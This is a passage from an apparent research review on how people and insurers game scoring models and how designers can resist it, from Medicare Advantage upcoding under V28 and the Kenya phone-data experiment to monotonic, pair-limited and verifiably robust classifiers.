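CMS also made some weights equal. The three diabetes categories, which range from severe acute complications to no complications, all have a weight of 0.166 for the group in the example. Three heart failure categories share a weight of 0.360. A plan can no longer raise the weight for diabetes by adding a complication, but it still gains by recording diabetes. The three dementia categories also share a weight, but that is because the codes for severity were too new to appear in the data, not because CMS was trying to prevent upcoding.

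In *Medicare Advantage coding intensity during the first year*, Johnson measured the effect of the redesign for MedPAC by calculating 2024 scores under both models. After adjustment for age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and residence in an institution, scores in private plans were 18 percent higher than in traditional Medicare under V24 and 9 percent higher under V28.

The reduction was generally larger for insurers that had recorded more diagnoses:

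| Insurer's excess under V24 | Share of enrollment | Average change under V28, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Over 25% | 1.5% | −23.3 |
| 20 to 25% | 20.0% | −11.5 |
| 15 to 20% | 30.8% | −8.5 |
| 10 to 15% | 19.3% | −5.5 |
| 5 to 10% | 4.2% | −5.0 |
| 0 to 5% | 9.1% | −7.9 |

The last row does not fit the pattern, and the first covers very few people. Still, V28 affected the heaviest coders much more than a uniform cut of the same size would have. Payments in 2024 used two-thirds of the V24 score and one-third of the V28 score, and Johnson estimates that plans would have received $10 billion more under V24 alone.

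Both calculations used the same people and diagnoses, so the drop from 18 to 9 percent comes from the model, not from a change in plans' behaviour. The result therefore shows little about how well V28 works as a defence once plans adapt to it. The diagnoses date from 2023, when plans had only just learned V28's final design. In the terms of Hardt and colleagues' game, Jury had published a new rule but Contestant had barely had time to respond. Johnson warns that the gap may change as insurers adapt.

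The redesigned model, V28, predicted individual costs slightly better than the old one. The share of cost variation it explained rose from 12.57 to 13.55 percent for the group in the example, and it rose in every other group too. But V28 also used newer data, which may have hidden a loss of accuracy from removing the codes.

### Interactions after the redesign

The fall from 18 to 9 percent is evidence for removing features that are easy to manipulate and for making related weights equal. V28 kept the disease interactions and the count, so the fall is not evidence about the effect of removing interactions.

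Johnson also looked at the ten conditions that contributed most to the gap under V24. The codes that V28 dropped accounted for 30 percent of the difference in how often plans and traditional Medicare recorded these conditions, and 14 codes alone accounted for 23 percent. The remaining 70 percent came from codes that V28 kept, mainly those for diabetes, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and morbid obesity.

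All four of these conditions add to the count, and the first three also appear in the disease interactions. The interactions therefore probably make the remaining differences in coding more valuable. Johnson, MedPAC and CMS do not isolate the share of extra payment that comes from interaction terms. To estimate it, an analyst could refit V28 without the interactions and the count, score both populations again, and see how much of the 9 percent gap remained.

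The worked example cannot provide that estimate, because three of the woman's four existing conditions interact with heart failure. If a plan recorded heart failure for a patient whose only other condition was morbid obesity, the interactions would add nothing to the patient's score.

### Favourable selection and the $76 billion

MedPAC projects that in 2026 the government will spend 14 percent more on people in private plans than it would have spent on them in traditional Medicare. This comes to $76 billion:

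| Component | Effect on spending |
|---|---|
| Favourable selection | +$57 billion |
| Heavier coding | +$22 billion |
| Difference before these two effects | −$3 billion |
| Total | +$76 billion |

Favourable selection means private plans tend to attract people who cost less than their scores predict. Suppose two people have the same diagnoses and score, but one avoids doctors and the other sees them often. A plan would receive the same amount for either person, so it gains if the first joins and the second stays in traditional Medicare.

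This can happen without anyone changing a diagnosis, so most of the $76 billion is not evidence of upcoding. Plans can still influence who joins, for instance through the benefits they offer. If the model overestimated the cost of some combination of illnesses, a plan could profit by attracting people with that combination. MedPAC does not say how much of the $57 billion, if any, comes from this.

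The coding estimate already takes the 5.9 percent cut in scores into account. MedPAC projects that plans' scores will be about 10 percent too high in 2026 before the cut and about 4 percent too high after it. The law requires a cut of at least 5.9 percent, and CMS has never imposed a larger one.

A uniform cut also treats insurers alike even though their coding differs widely. In 2024, 16 percent of enrollees were in plans whose excess coding was smaller than the cut, so those plans lost more from the cut than they had gained from excess coding. Eight insurers had scores more than 20 percent above the level in traditional Medicare. Separate cuts for each insurer would require a reliable statistical method for telling whether high scores come from upcoding or from sicker patients.

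A year earlier, MedPAC had put the extra payment at 20 percent for 2025. It attributes the lower figure mainly to the full introduction of V28 and to new data showing slower growth in plans' scores.

### The dispute over the estimates

The coding estimate assumes that people in private plans are no sicker than people of the same age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and institutional status in traditional Medicare. Johnson acknowledges that the method counts any remaining difference in scores as coding. If plans enrolled sicker people, the estimate would be too high. MedPAC's work on selection gives some reason to doubt that they do, since it finds that enrollees would cost less than their scores predict even without management by the plan. However, low spending doesn't prove good health, because some people may simply use less care.

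CMS takes a more favourable view of its model than MedPAC does. In its 2024 report, CMS told Congress that payments were appropriate for plans' expected costs, citing ratios of predicted to actual spending that are close to 1 for most large groups of patients. But these ratios come from traditional Medicare, where doctors benefit much less from upcoding. A model that predicts accurately there can still lead to overpayments to private plans that record more diagnoses or attract patients who cost less to treat. CMS had not finished assessing the plans' own cost data when it wrote the report.

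When CMS proposed V28, many commenters warned that it would force plans to cut benefits, and that plans would have less reason to find diseases early if the codes no longer raised their payments. CMS replied that total payments would still rise by 3.32 percent in 2024, and that plans benefit from treating disease early whether or not a code raises the score, because they have to pay for their members' care. The prediction about benefits has not come true overall. MedPAC reports that rebates, which fund most extra benefits, reached a record average of $2,660 per enrollee in 2026.

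The argument resumed when CMS proposed its rules for 2027, which included new weights estimated from 2023 diagnoses and 2024 costs. CMS also wanted to stop counting diagnoses from chart reviews that a plan had not linked to a particular visit. AHIP (2026), the insurers' trade association, supported using newer data and limiting these chart reviews. But it objected that the changes, combined with low projected growth in payments, would leave the programme short of money.

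In April 2026 CMS decided to keep the existing weights and give insurers more time to adjust to V28. It went ahead with the limit on chart reviews but made an exception for people who switch insurers. It also stopped counting diagnoses from audio-only appointments. Patil and Schmidt, writing for Georgetown University, observe that CMS often softens or delays policies that would significantly cut payments, particularly when the industry objects.

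Keeping the old weights matters for upcoding. The proposed weights were on average 14.3 percent lower for both lung and kidney conditions. CMS found that the changes arose mainly because doctors in traditional Medicare had begun to record more diagnoses. In the example of 100 patients, if doctors also recorded the 40 mild cases, the average extra cost per recorded case would fall from $5,000 to $3,400, and new weights would reflect that drop. Under the old weights, plans continue to receive the higher amount. In a January fact sheet, CMS (2026) expected the coding trend to raise plans' risk scores by another 2.45 percent on average in 2027.

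## Training models that expect manipulation

Most designers train a scoring model as if people's features will stay the same once the model is in use. When its accuracy falls, they may retrain it on newer data, often while keeping the rule secret. Less commonly, they estimate how people will respond before releasing a rule, and choose one that will still work once people have responded. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) compare these approaches in simulations in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, a later version of their 2020 work on manipulation-proof machine learning. They then test a rule that anticipates manipulation against an ordinary one in a field experiment.

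### Why retraining may not find a good rule

Suppose a lender wants to predict a quality that has a variance of 1 across people. The lender uses a single feature, which equals the quality when nobody manipulates it. The score is the feature times a weight, plus a constant. Half the people cannot manipulate the feature. The other half raise it by 6.3 times the weight, because a larger weight makes manipulation more worthwhile. The ability to manipulate is unrelated to the quality, and the lender always sets the constant correctly, so only the weight matters.

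The lender starts with a weight of 1, which is perfect for the original data. People respond, the feature becomes a poor guide to quality, and retraining lowers the weight to 0.09. Manipulation now hardly pays, so the feature becomes informative again, and the next round of retraining raises the weight to 0.92. In general,

new weight = 1 / (1 + 10 × old weight²),

where 10 is the variance that manipulation adds to the feature when the weight is 1.

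| Round | Weight | Squared error on the training data | Squared error after people respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 7.28 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Later odd rounds | 0.89 | 0.11 | 6.21 |
| Later even rounds | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.79 |

The weight ends up alternating between 0.89 and 0.11. A weight of 0.32 would give an error of 0.57, lower than in any of these rounds, but retraining never reaches it. Each round optimizes the weight for the manipulation that the previous weight caused, not for the manipulation that the new weight will cause. Retraining would leave a weight of 0.39 unchanged, but its error is 0.61, still higher than at 0.32.

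Björkegren and colleagues simulate a harsher case with three features, in which half the people find manipulation ten times easier than the rest. An ordinary regression has an average squared error of 0.25 on the training data and about 4,200 once people manipulate their features in response. After 1,000 rounds of retraining, the error still alternates between roughly 8,400 and 1,100. A rule that anticipates the manipulation has an error of 6.86.

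Retraining works much better if the designer keeps the old data. In the final online appendix to their paper, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) retrain the same model on data from every earlier round instead of only the latest one. The weights then settle, and the error is 7.19, only slightly higher than with the rule that anticipates manipulation. This still takes several rounds, and people can exploit the model in the meantime.

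### The cost matrix

To anticipate the response, a designer needs to know what manipulation costs. Björkegren and colleagues assume that the cost rises with the square of the change. For two features that a person changes by d₁ and d₂,

cost = ½c₁₁d₁² + c₁₂d₁d₂ + ½c₂₂d₂².

In a cost matrix C, the diagonal entries c₁₁ and c₂₂ measure how hard each feature is to change alone. The off-diagonal entry c₁₂ is the interaction. It equals the cost of changing both features by one unit each, minus the sum of the costs of making each change alone.

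The rule is linear, with weights β. Each person benefits in proportion to their score, so they keep changing their features until the cost of a little more change equals its benefit. This happens when Cd = β, where d is the list of changes, so someone whose natural features are x ends up with x + C⁻¹β.

The table shows the changes a person makes when c₁₁ and c₂₂ are both 4:

| Weights in the rule | Changes if c₁₂ = 0 | Changes if c₁₂ = −2 |
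|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 3 and 3 |
| 6 and 0 | 1.5 and 0 | 2 and 1 |

When c₁₂ is −2, the person manipulates twice as much under the first rule. Under the second rule, they change a feature that adds nothing to their score because doing so makes the other feature easier to change.

An interaction in the score can have the same effect. Suppose the designer adds 2 × (first feature) × (second feature) to the score and c₁₂ is zero. For someone who starts with both features at zero, changing both now adds an extra 2d₁d₂ to their score, the same amount they would have saved if c₁₂ had been −2. With weights of 6 and 6, they again change each feature by 3. Someone who starts at 1 and 0 changes the features by about 3.3 and 3.7. The formula x + C⁻¹β no longer applies, because the best change now depends on where a person starts.

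For linear rules, Björkegren and colleagues choose the constant α and the weights β that minimise the average of

[y − α − β′(x + C⁻¹β)]²,

where y is the score the person ought to get, and β′ means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. An ordinary regression leaves out C⁻¹β. Here β appears twice because the weights both calculate the score and create the incentive to manipulate.

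If everyone has the same costs, they all shift their features by the same amount, and the designer can cancel this out by lowering α. People waste effort, but the scores stay accurate. Scores become less accurate when some people can manipulate their features more easily than others, so the method usually gives less weight to features for which these differences are large. In simulations where c₁₂ was sufficiently negative, the method reduced the weights on both features.

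Manipulation can improve predictions. In one simulation, the people who deserved high scores found manipulation easier. The squared error of an ordinary regression fell from 24.6 to 20.5 after people responded to the model, and the new method reduced it to 10.4. When deserving people found manipulation harder, the ordinary regression's error rose to 80.1, compared with 29.5 for the new method.

### The Kenya experiment

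Many lenders in Kenya use data from applicants' phones to decide on small loans. Björkegren and colleagues cite a report of a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's approvals for several months, then took $30,000 in a day. Regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to what an app predicted about them.

The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts. In some weeks, participants received a fixed payment and had no reason to change their behaviour. In others, the app paid them for one randomly chosen behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers used the difference to estimate manipulation costs. They estimated that paying one cent per action would lead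 a typical person to send about 29 more texts a week, but to make only two more calls and receive one more.

In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they had a high income, for example, or scored well on an intelligence test. The app used either a standard rule or a robust one that allowed for manipulation. The standard rule came from LASSO, a regression method that shrinks weights and drops weak features. Each rule had at most three features, so that participants could understand it. These are the rules for income, in US cents per action:

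| Behaviour | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Making a call | +0.63 | +0.54 |
| Sending a text | −0.40 | −0.11 |
| Receiving a text | +0.07 | 0 |
| Sending or receiving a text in the evening | 0 | −0.12 |

The researchers told some participants only what the app was trying to guess. Others saw the weights and a calculator that showed what they would earn. The table gives the typical error in the payments (the root mean squared error), across all the qualities the app tried to guess:

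| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23 percent, while disclosing the robust rule raised its error by about 11 percent. Switching from the hidden standard rule to the disclosed robust rule raised the error by 9.3 percent. The four error values are the same in the August 2026 appendix.

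When both rules were public, the robust rule's error was 11 percent lower than the standard rule's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference could easily have been chance. The average gain might be smaller in other applications, because Björkegren and colleagues chose qualities for which the two rules differed enough to compare. Their behavioural model ranked the two disclosed rules correctly and predicted the robust rule's error well, at $4.02. But it overestimated the error of the more vulnerable standard rule, predicting $7.78 when the actual error was $4.64.

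All the rules in the experiment were linear, so the scores included no interactions between features. The researchers also set every off-diagonal cost to zero because they could not estimate these costs precisely. There were some signs that rewarding one behavior affected another. For instance, paying people for missed incoming calls also led them to send more texts, perhaps to ask contacts to ring them. The experiment is good evidence that designers can prepare for manipulation, but it does not test whether they can prepare for people who exploit interactions.

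### Training non-linear models

A person's best response is much harder to work out when the model is non-linear and has a cut-off. A common shortcut is to replace the yes-or-no decision with the underlying score and assume that people raise their score until a further increase would cost more than it adds. Geary and colleagues show that this leads to two kinds of mistake. Suppose the score equals a single feature, the cut-off is 0, acceptance is worth 2, and moving a distance d costs d²/2. Under the shortcut, everyone moves up by 1. Someone at −0.2 goes to 0.8, although reaching 0 would be enough. Someone at −1.5 stops at −0.5 and is rejected, although reaching 0 would cost only about 1.1, less than acceptance is worth.

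Geary and colleagues instead look for the lowest-cost change that gets a person accepted, provided the cost is below 2. Their algorithm adjusts the person's features to reduce the cost, with one penalty if the model still rejects the person and another if the cost is too high. It raises each penalty, called a Lagrange multiplier, when the corresponding condition fails. If the person is still rejected or the cost is still too high at the end, the algorithm restores their original features. Every manipulation it reports therefore works within the simulation, but it may miss others because the search can get stuck when the model is non-linear.

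For neural networks, this method found more successful manipulations than the shortcut on eight of nine datasets. On the Give Me Some Credit data, it reversed 21 percent of the network's decisions, compared with 5 percent for the shortcut. The method reversed 25 percent of a linear model's decisions on the same data. The network had been easier to exploit than the linear model in their 2025 experiment, so the results don't show that neural networks are generally easier to exploit.

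The next step is to train a model against these responses. Suppose some unqualified people have changed their features just enough to reach a cut-off. If the training method treats their new features as fixed, raising the cut-off slightly seems to reject them all. But they would change their features again to reach the new cut-off, as long as acceptance was still worth it. Geary and colleagues therefore calculate how each person's best response shifts when the model changes, and include this in every training step. They use the implicit function theorem, a result from calculus that gives the shift without searching for the best response again after each small change to the model.

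The table shows the accuracy of neural networks after simulated manipulation on five of the nine datasets:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Responses treated as fixed | Responses that shift with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 61.2% | 60.8% | 64.2% |
| Bank Customer Churn | 80.8% | 81.3% | 85.5% |
| Houses | 93.3% | 95.1% | 96.0% |
| HR Analytics | 78.8% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Mobile c36 | 62.2% | 86.0% | 64.5% |

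The full method was best or tied for best on seven of the nine datasets, though several of the differences were within the margin of error. On Mobile c36, treating the responses as fixed worked far better than the full method. The tests used simulated responses similar to those in training, which probably favours the robust models, since real people may respond differently.

Robust training can make a model less accurate for people who don't manipulate their data. In the 2025 experiment, Geary and colleagues trained a robust network that classified 62.5 percent of unmanipulated credit records correctly, compared with 73.6 percent for an ordinary network. Under the strongest simulated manipulation, the robust network's accuracy was 54.3 percent and the ordinary network's was 50.0 percent, no better than chance. If a random share of people manipulated their records this strongly, the robust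 network would be more accurate overall only when that share was above about 72 percent.

### When to drop a manipulable feature

Many designers drop the features that are easiest to manipulate, which sometimes works nearly as well as using a robust rule. Using the costs from Kenya, Björkegren and colleagues calculated the effect of limiting the standard method to the half of the behaviours that were harder to manipulate. The predicted error of a public rule for income fell from $3.88 to $3.60, almost as low as the robust rule's $3.59. For intelligence, the same restriction made the rule very slightly worse than the standard one because it removed useful features.

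*Strategic Feature Selection* (Kaur, Patil and colleagues, 2026) examines when dropping features helps. It combines dropping features with ridge regression, which uses a single penalty to shrink all the weights. Smaller weights give people less reason to manipulate their features, but the model then makes less use of the information in those features.

Dropping a manipulable feature helps most when the model has another feature that carries much of the same information and is harder to fake. Dropping it does harm when it is a good predictor and nothing can replace it. If all the features are about equally easy to manipulate, the designer can often keep them and increase the penalty on large weights. If some are much easier to manipulate than others, a single penalty will shrink some weights too much and others too little, which is a reason to drop the easy ones.

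Kaur and colleagues tested this on simulated upcoding in Medicare Advantage. They started with 5,000 artificial patients whose diagnoses came from survey data unaffected by coding incentives, and calculated costs from the published V28 weights. They then simulated upcoding from the coding differences Kronick and colleagues had found between private plans and traditional Medicare. Of the 115 conditions in the payment model, 30 occurred in the data.

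The new method kept 25 of these 30 conditions and had a squared error about 40 percent lower than ridge regression with all of them. It also did better than Kronick and colleagues' proposal to drop the ten groups of diagnoses that contributed most to heavier coding. It kept every condition from those groups that occurred in the data. But the method had an advantage because it was given the manipulation costs used in the simulation. The simulation also left out Medicare's disease interactions, so it doesn't show which interactions a designer should keep.

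In this model, a simpler correction would have worked even better: subtracting the same amount from every score. Every insurer has the same costs, so upcoding raises all scores equally, and a designer who knew the costs could calculate how much to subtract. Kaur and colleagues show that no other method can beat this. Medicare's uniform cut of 5.9 percent is similar, but it subtracts a percentage of each score instead of a fixed amount. The methods that Kaur and colleagues compare cannot subtract a fixed amount, because they assume that officials can make only a few adjustments.

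### Making faking less worthwhile

Economists have also studied rules that reduce the gain from faking. In the earlier lender example, an applicant with neither A nor B could acquire both for 12 and get an approval worth 15, for a profit of 3. Suppose the lender also randomly approves one in five applicants who lack the pair. An applicant who does nothing now expects to gain 0.2 × 15 = 3, the same as the profit from faking, so faking no longer pays. The lender wrongly approves a fifth of these applicants instead of all of them. Applicants who already have A can still profit by buying B for 6, so to deter them the lender would need to approve more of them at random.

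*Test design under falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) finds a similar effect. As *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) describes it, the best test may approve some undeserving applicants because this gives people less reason to falsify. Such a test becomes less useful as the cost of faking falls. If an AI tool lowered the cost of faking the pair from 12 to 3, the lender would have to approve four in five of the applicants who lacked the pair, and the test would hardly distinguish between applicants.

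Employers already face this problem with job applications. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* cites evidence from 2025 that AI assistance can make cover letters less informative, although other research finds the effect depends on the applicant's expertise. It also describes a model by Ashlagi and colleagues in which a firm responds by giving more weight to experience. The firm may then reject inexperienced applicants who would have been good at the job. A fairly cheap assessment partway through hiring can give them another chance.

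Applicants may still have to spend a lot on written applications even when these no longer help an employer choose. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* finds that this can happen under the hiring rule that is best for the employer. An employer that ignores applicants' costs has little reason to change the rule.

*Screening AI-equipped applicants* also reports that the best weight on manipulable data shrinks towards zero as people's ability to game it becomes more unequal relative to their natural differences. In the retraining example, if the variance from manipulation rose from 10 to 1,000, the lender's best weight on the feature would fall from 0.32 to 0.08. The lender would then have to rely on other features, including ones that exclude good applicants who haven't had a chance to acquire them.

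### When honest people have to manipulate

A designer who raises a cut-off to offset manipulation also raises it for honest people. Geary and colleagues acknowledge that some qualified people who might not otherwise have manipulated must then do so or risk rejection. They add that nobody has found an adequate solution.

The burden is heavier for people who find manipulation difficult. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and everyone with a true score of 50 or more is qualified. Half the people can raise their score by 10 points and the other half by only 2.

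| Cut-off | Wrongly accepted, among those who can add 10 | Wrongly rejected, among those who can add 2 | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 8% | 0% | 4% |
| 56 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 60 | 0% | 8% | 4% |

All three cut-offs are equally accurate, but they harm different people. At 60, the designer judges everyone who is good at manipulating correctly, so the only people wrongly rejected are those who are not good at it. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan gave an early account of this kind of inequality between people with different manipulation costs in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2019).

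Participants in Kenya also differed in how easily they could manipulate their phone use. Those who described their technical skills as advanced found it about 9 percent easier. When differences that the survey didn't explain are included, people at the 90th percentile of this ability found it twice as easy as those at the 10th.

A robust rule may add to this inequality. If the people a designer wants to reward tend to be good at manipulating, Björkegren and colleagues' method can give more weight to the features those people manipulate. This makes the scores more accurate on average, but a deserving person who is bad at manipulating gets a lower score.

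### Mistakes about costs and knowledge

All these methods depend on estimates of how hard manipulation is, which people are not very good at guessing. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including 13 experts, how Kenyans would respond to payments for different kinds of phone use. Respondents generally thought manipulation would be easier than it was, and their estimates had a correlation of only 0.30 with those from the experiment. Rough estimates can still help. A public rule for predicting income had a predicted error of $3.64 when it used the survey's estimates, compared with $3.88 for the standard rule. Using the survey's estimates did not improve predictions of intelligence.

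The simple correction of subtracting the expected manipulation from every score is especially sensitive to wrong costs. In an example from Kaur and colleagues, one feature predicts the outcome, and another has a correlation of 0.98 with it and is harder to fake. The designer thinks people will raise the first feature by 1.5 for each unit of weight, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.5. The table shows how much squared error manipulation and the designer's changes could add in the worst case:

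| Method | Worst-case added error |
|---|---|
| Keep the first feature and subtract the expected manipulation | 1.00 |
| Use both features and shrink their weights | 0.24 |
| Use only the second feature | 0.27 |
| Use only the second feature and shrink its weight | 0.17 |

Assuming that each feature has a separate cost can be a serious mistake when changing one feature lowers the cost of changing another. In the cost matrix example, a designer who assumed c₁₂ was zero when it was −2 would expect people to change each feature by 1.5, but they would change each by 3. People may also respond differently to rewards and penalties. Participants in Kenya seemed to respond less when the app deducted money for a behaviour than when it paid them for one, though this is based on few deductions.

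Designers can also overestimate what people know. In the Kenya study, participants' behaviour moved in the rewarded direction in 75.4 percent of the estimates when the rules were public, but in only 38.5 percent when they were hidden. A designer who expects full knowledge may correct for manipulation that never happens. But what people know can change quickly, for example when a broker works out the rule and starts advising customers.

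Finally, a designer may mistake manipulated data for honest data. Kaur and colleagues assume that the designer has records from before anyone had a reason to manipulate, and the Kenya experiment created such records by starting with fixed payments. Björkegren and colleagues offer a method for rules already in use, but it requires random changes to the rule and depends more on the behavioural model being right. Without honest data, a bank like the one Berg and colleagues studied might train its next model on figures that loan officers had adjusted to get applications approved.

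## Limiting interactions and raising the cost of false inputs

Training against manipulation requires estimates of how people will respond. A designer can instead restrict the form of the score so that combinations that are cheap to fake add little to it, or make those combinations more expensive to fake. The latter two approaches treat honest people differently, as the earlier lender example shows. The lender's score is 10A + 10B + 25AB, with a cut-off of 40. Each feature costs 6 to acquire and approval is worth 15, so unqualified applicants gain by buying both.

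### Monotonic models

A monotonic model never lowers the score when a given feature rises. Regulation requires monotonicity in credit scoring, insurance pricing and some clinical tools, according to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026). XGBoost and a similar library, LightGBM, impose it by restricting the splits they consider while building each tree and limiting the values at the ends of its branches, as Koklev explains in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025).

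Requiring a score to be monotonic prevents reversals like the one in the hiring example, because people can't gain by hiding a good feature. It doesn't stop applicants from buying A or B to raise the lender's score, which is already monotonic. Adding either feature raises that score by 10 points, or by 35 if the applicant already has the other.

Koklev measured how much the constraint reduces predictive performance on five public datasets of loans and company bankruptcies. The table shows the average change across three software libraries, relative to unconstrained models. The Brier score is the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes, so an increase means worse predictions.

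| Dataset | Training records | Constrained features | Loss of AUC | Increase in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| German Credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Taiwan Credit | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish Bankruptcy | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |

The constraint barely reduced performance on the two largest datasets. It reduced performance most on the Polish data, where Koklev had constrained many features relative to the number of records. Choosing the wrong direction does far more damage. When Koklev deliberately reversed the constraints on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the AUC fell by 21.2 percent. Koklev therefore recommends leaving a feature such as age unconstrained unless there is good evidence for a direction.

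### A short list of permitted pairs

A stricter approach is to allow only single-feature effects and a few chosen pairs. *BAM* (2026) gives the general form:

score = constant + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The first sum has one term for each feature, and the second has one for each pair. Setting a pair's term to zero removes that interaction. The best-known model of this kind is the explainable boosting machine (EBM). *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes the training algorithm, which fits a small tree to one feature, uses the next feature to fit a tree to the remaining errors, and cycles through all the features many times. It then fits the pairs in a similar way. Normally an algorithm picks the pairs that improve predictions most, but a designer can leave out any pair that would be easy to exploit.

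The result has no interactions among three or more features, and a reviewer can inspect each remaining pair as a table or a heat map. If the lender leaves AB off the list, the additive approximation calculated earlier gives the pair 24.75 points, which closes the exploitable region. But the lender then also refuses honest people who have both features. Lowering the cut-off to 24 would accept them, along with everyone who buys the pair. No restriction on the score can separate the two groups, because people with the same features always get the same score.

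Limiting a model to pairwise interactions often reduces accuracy only slightly. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested a model built from smooth curves for single features and pairs on 300 datasets. It ranked in the top third of about 30 methods. A model with only single features did worse, and adding three-way terms in early trials brought no significant improvement. *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing* (2026) cites two studies in which EBMs predicted insurance data about as well as XGBoost or slightly better. In all these studies, however, the designers were free to keep the most useful pairs. Accuracy could fall further if they had to remove the pair that is easiest to exploit and it was also one of the best predictors.

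Pair-limited models may also behave better in regions without training data, where strategic users often end up. Dimitriadis and colleagues cut a connected region out of each of 40 datasets, trained on the rest and tested inside the gap. Their model lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). The advantage may come from their model's smooth curves rather than its limit on interactions, since LightGBM uses trees.

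### Caps on what a pair can add

A designer who wants to keep an interaction can limit its size. If the lender caps the interaction between A and B at 15 points, the pair earns 10 + 10 + 15 = 35. Buying both features is then no longer enough for approval, but honest applicants who have both also fall 5 points short.

The lender can apply the cap to the finished score or include it in training. If it retrains the model, the other weights may change to make up for the lost points. The score 15A + 15B + 15AB stays within the cap, but A and B together add 45 points, which reopens the region. It would be safer to cap the total points from the two features, including their separate effects.

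The way the software stores the score can also mislead. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) warns that a score can be split into single-feature and pair terms in more than one way. The lender's score could be stored as separate terms of 10 each for A and B plus a pair term of 25, or as a pair term alone, with the values 0, 10, 10 and 45. Both give every applicant the same score, but the largest entry in the pair term is 25 in the first and 45 in the second. The mixed difference is 25 in both, so it is a better quantity to cap than the pair term's entries.

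Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, use a cap they call stability. Changing one feature may move the score by at most a constant c, whatever the values of the other features. In the lender example, if c is below 20, A and B together add less than 40 points, so the pair cannot reach the cut-off. The cap limits the interaction indirectly, because A can add at most c points even for someone who already has B.

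### Rules against deciding on a few cheap features

Chen and colleagues also train detectors for spam and other online abuse to resist this kind of manipulation. They first list the features that an attacker can change with little effort, such as the number of tweets an account posts. Under their high-confidence rule, if the model is at least 98 percent sure that an account is spam, changing any one of these features must not make the model classify the account as legitimate.

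Their redundancy rule extends this to groups of features. For Twitter accounts, they put the features that are easy for an attacker to change into four groups, covering the profile, links, mentions of other users, and the number of tweets. The rule requires that an attacker still fail after changing everything in one group, though changing features in two groups may succeed.

If the lender puts A and B in separate groups, the rule allows the pair to determine the outcome. Putting them in the same group prevents the pair from turning a clear rejection into an approval, but the lender would then need at least one other feature, because a score based only on A and B would have to give every applicant the same decision.

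Suppose the lender adds points for a long repayment record, which is hard to fake, and limits A and B to 35 points together. Applicants whose record earns fewer than 5 points can't pass by buying the pair, but those with 5 or more still can. The rule protects decisions about people far from the cut-off, but not borderline cases. Chen and colleagues use much the same rule, limiting how far easily manipulated features can move the score.

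### Guarantees for known cases and for every case

A local guarantee covers changes to known cases. A designer might take each past record, allow one change, and check that the decision stays the same. In the lender example, an applicant with neither feature who adds one goes from 0 to 10 points and is still rejected, so 81 percent of unqualified records pass this check. But all of these applicants can get approved by making two changes. Allowing two changes would reveal the problem, but the check would still not cover kinds of applicant missing from the records.

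A global guarantee covers every possible input. Chen and colleagues' method produces one by alternating between training and checking:

1. Ordinary boosting adds a tree to the model, which the software rewrites as a list of if-then rules that each add or subtract points.
2. A solver searches all possible inputs for two cases that break the required property.
3. If it finds such a pair, the software turns it into a constraint on the points and retrains the model under all the constraints found so far.
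4. When the solver proves that no violations remain, boosting adds the next tree.

In one example, a model scores websites on how likely they are to be secretly using visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. More background processes should make a site more suspicious, but the solver found that the model gave a site with three processes a lower score than an otherwise identical site with one. The software then required the site with three to get at least as many points as the site with one. The method can fail if no set of points satisfies all the constraints, though this did not happen in the experiments.

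Chen and colleagues tested the method on 4,000 websites, 40,000 Twitter accounts and about 423,000 links posted on Twitter. The results for accounts were:

| Guaranteed property | Spam accounts caught | Legitimate accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None (XGBoost) | 87.0% | 2.3% |
| Monotonicity | 83.2% | 3.2% |
| Stability | 86.0% | 2.1% |
| High confidence | 86.1% | 2.6% |
| Redundancy | 85.5% | 3.2% |
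| Small changes to all features have small effects | 83.9% | 2.5% |
| All five | 81.6% | 2.4% |

The high-confidence model caught 97.6 percent of spam links, compared with 99.0 percent for XGBoost, and wrongly flagged 5.4 percent of legitimate links, compared with 1.5 percent. A model without the cheap features caught only 79.9 percent of spam links. XGBoost trained in a minute, while the models with guarantees typically took 29 hours for accounts and three days for links.

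Some of these guarantees are weak. The stability rule for accounts let one feature that is cheap to change move the score by up to 8. If the score is in log-odds, a 98 percent probability of spam corresponds to 3.9, so a change of 8 could lower that probability to less than 2 percent. The model trained only for stability failed the high-confidence test. Chen and colleagues also tested neural networks trained with local versions of the rules. All of the networks for links violated the global rules, as did most of those for the other two datasets.

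### Newer methods for trees

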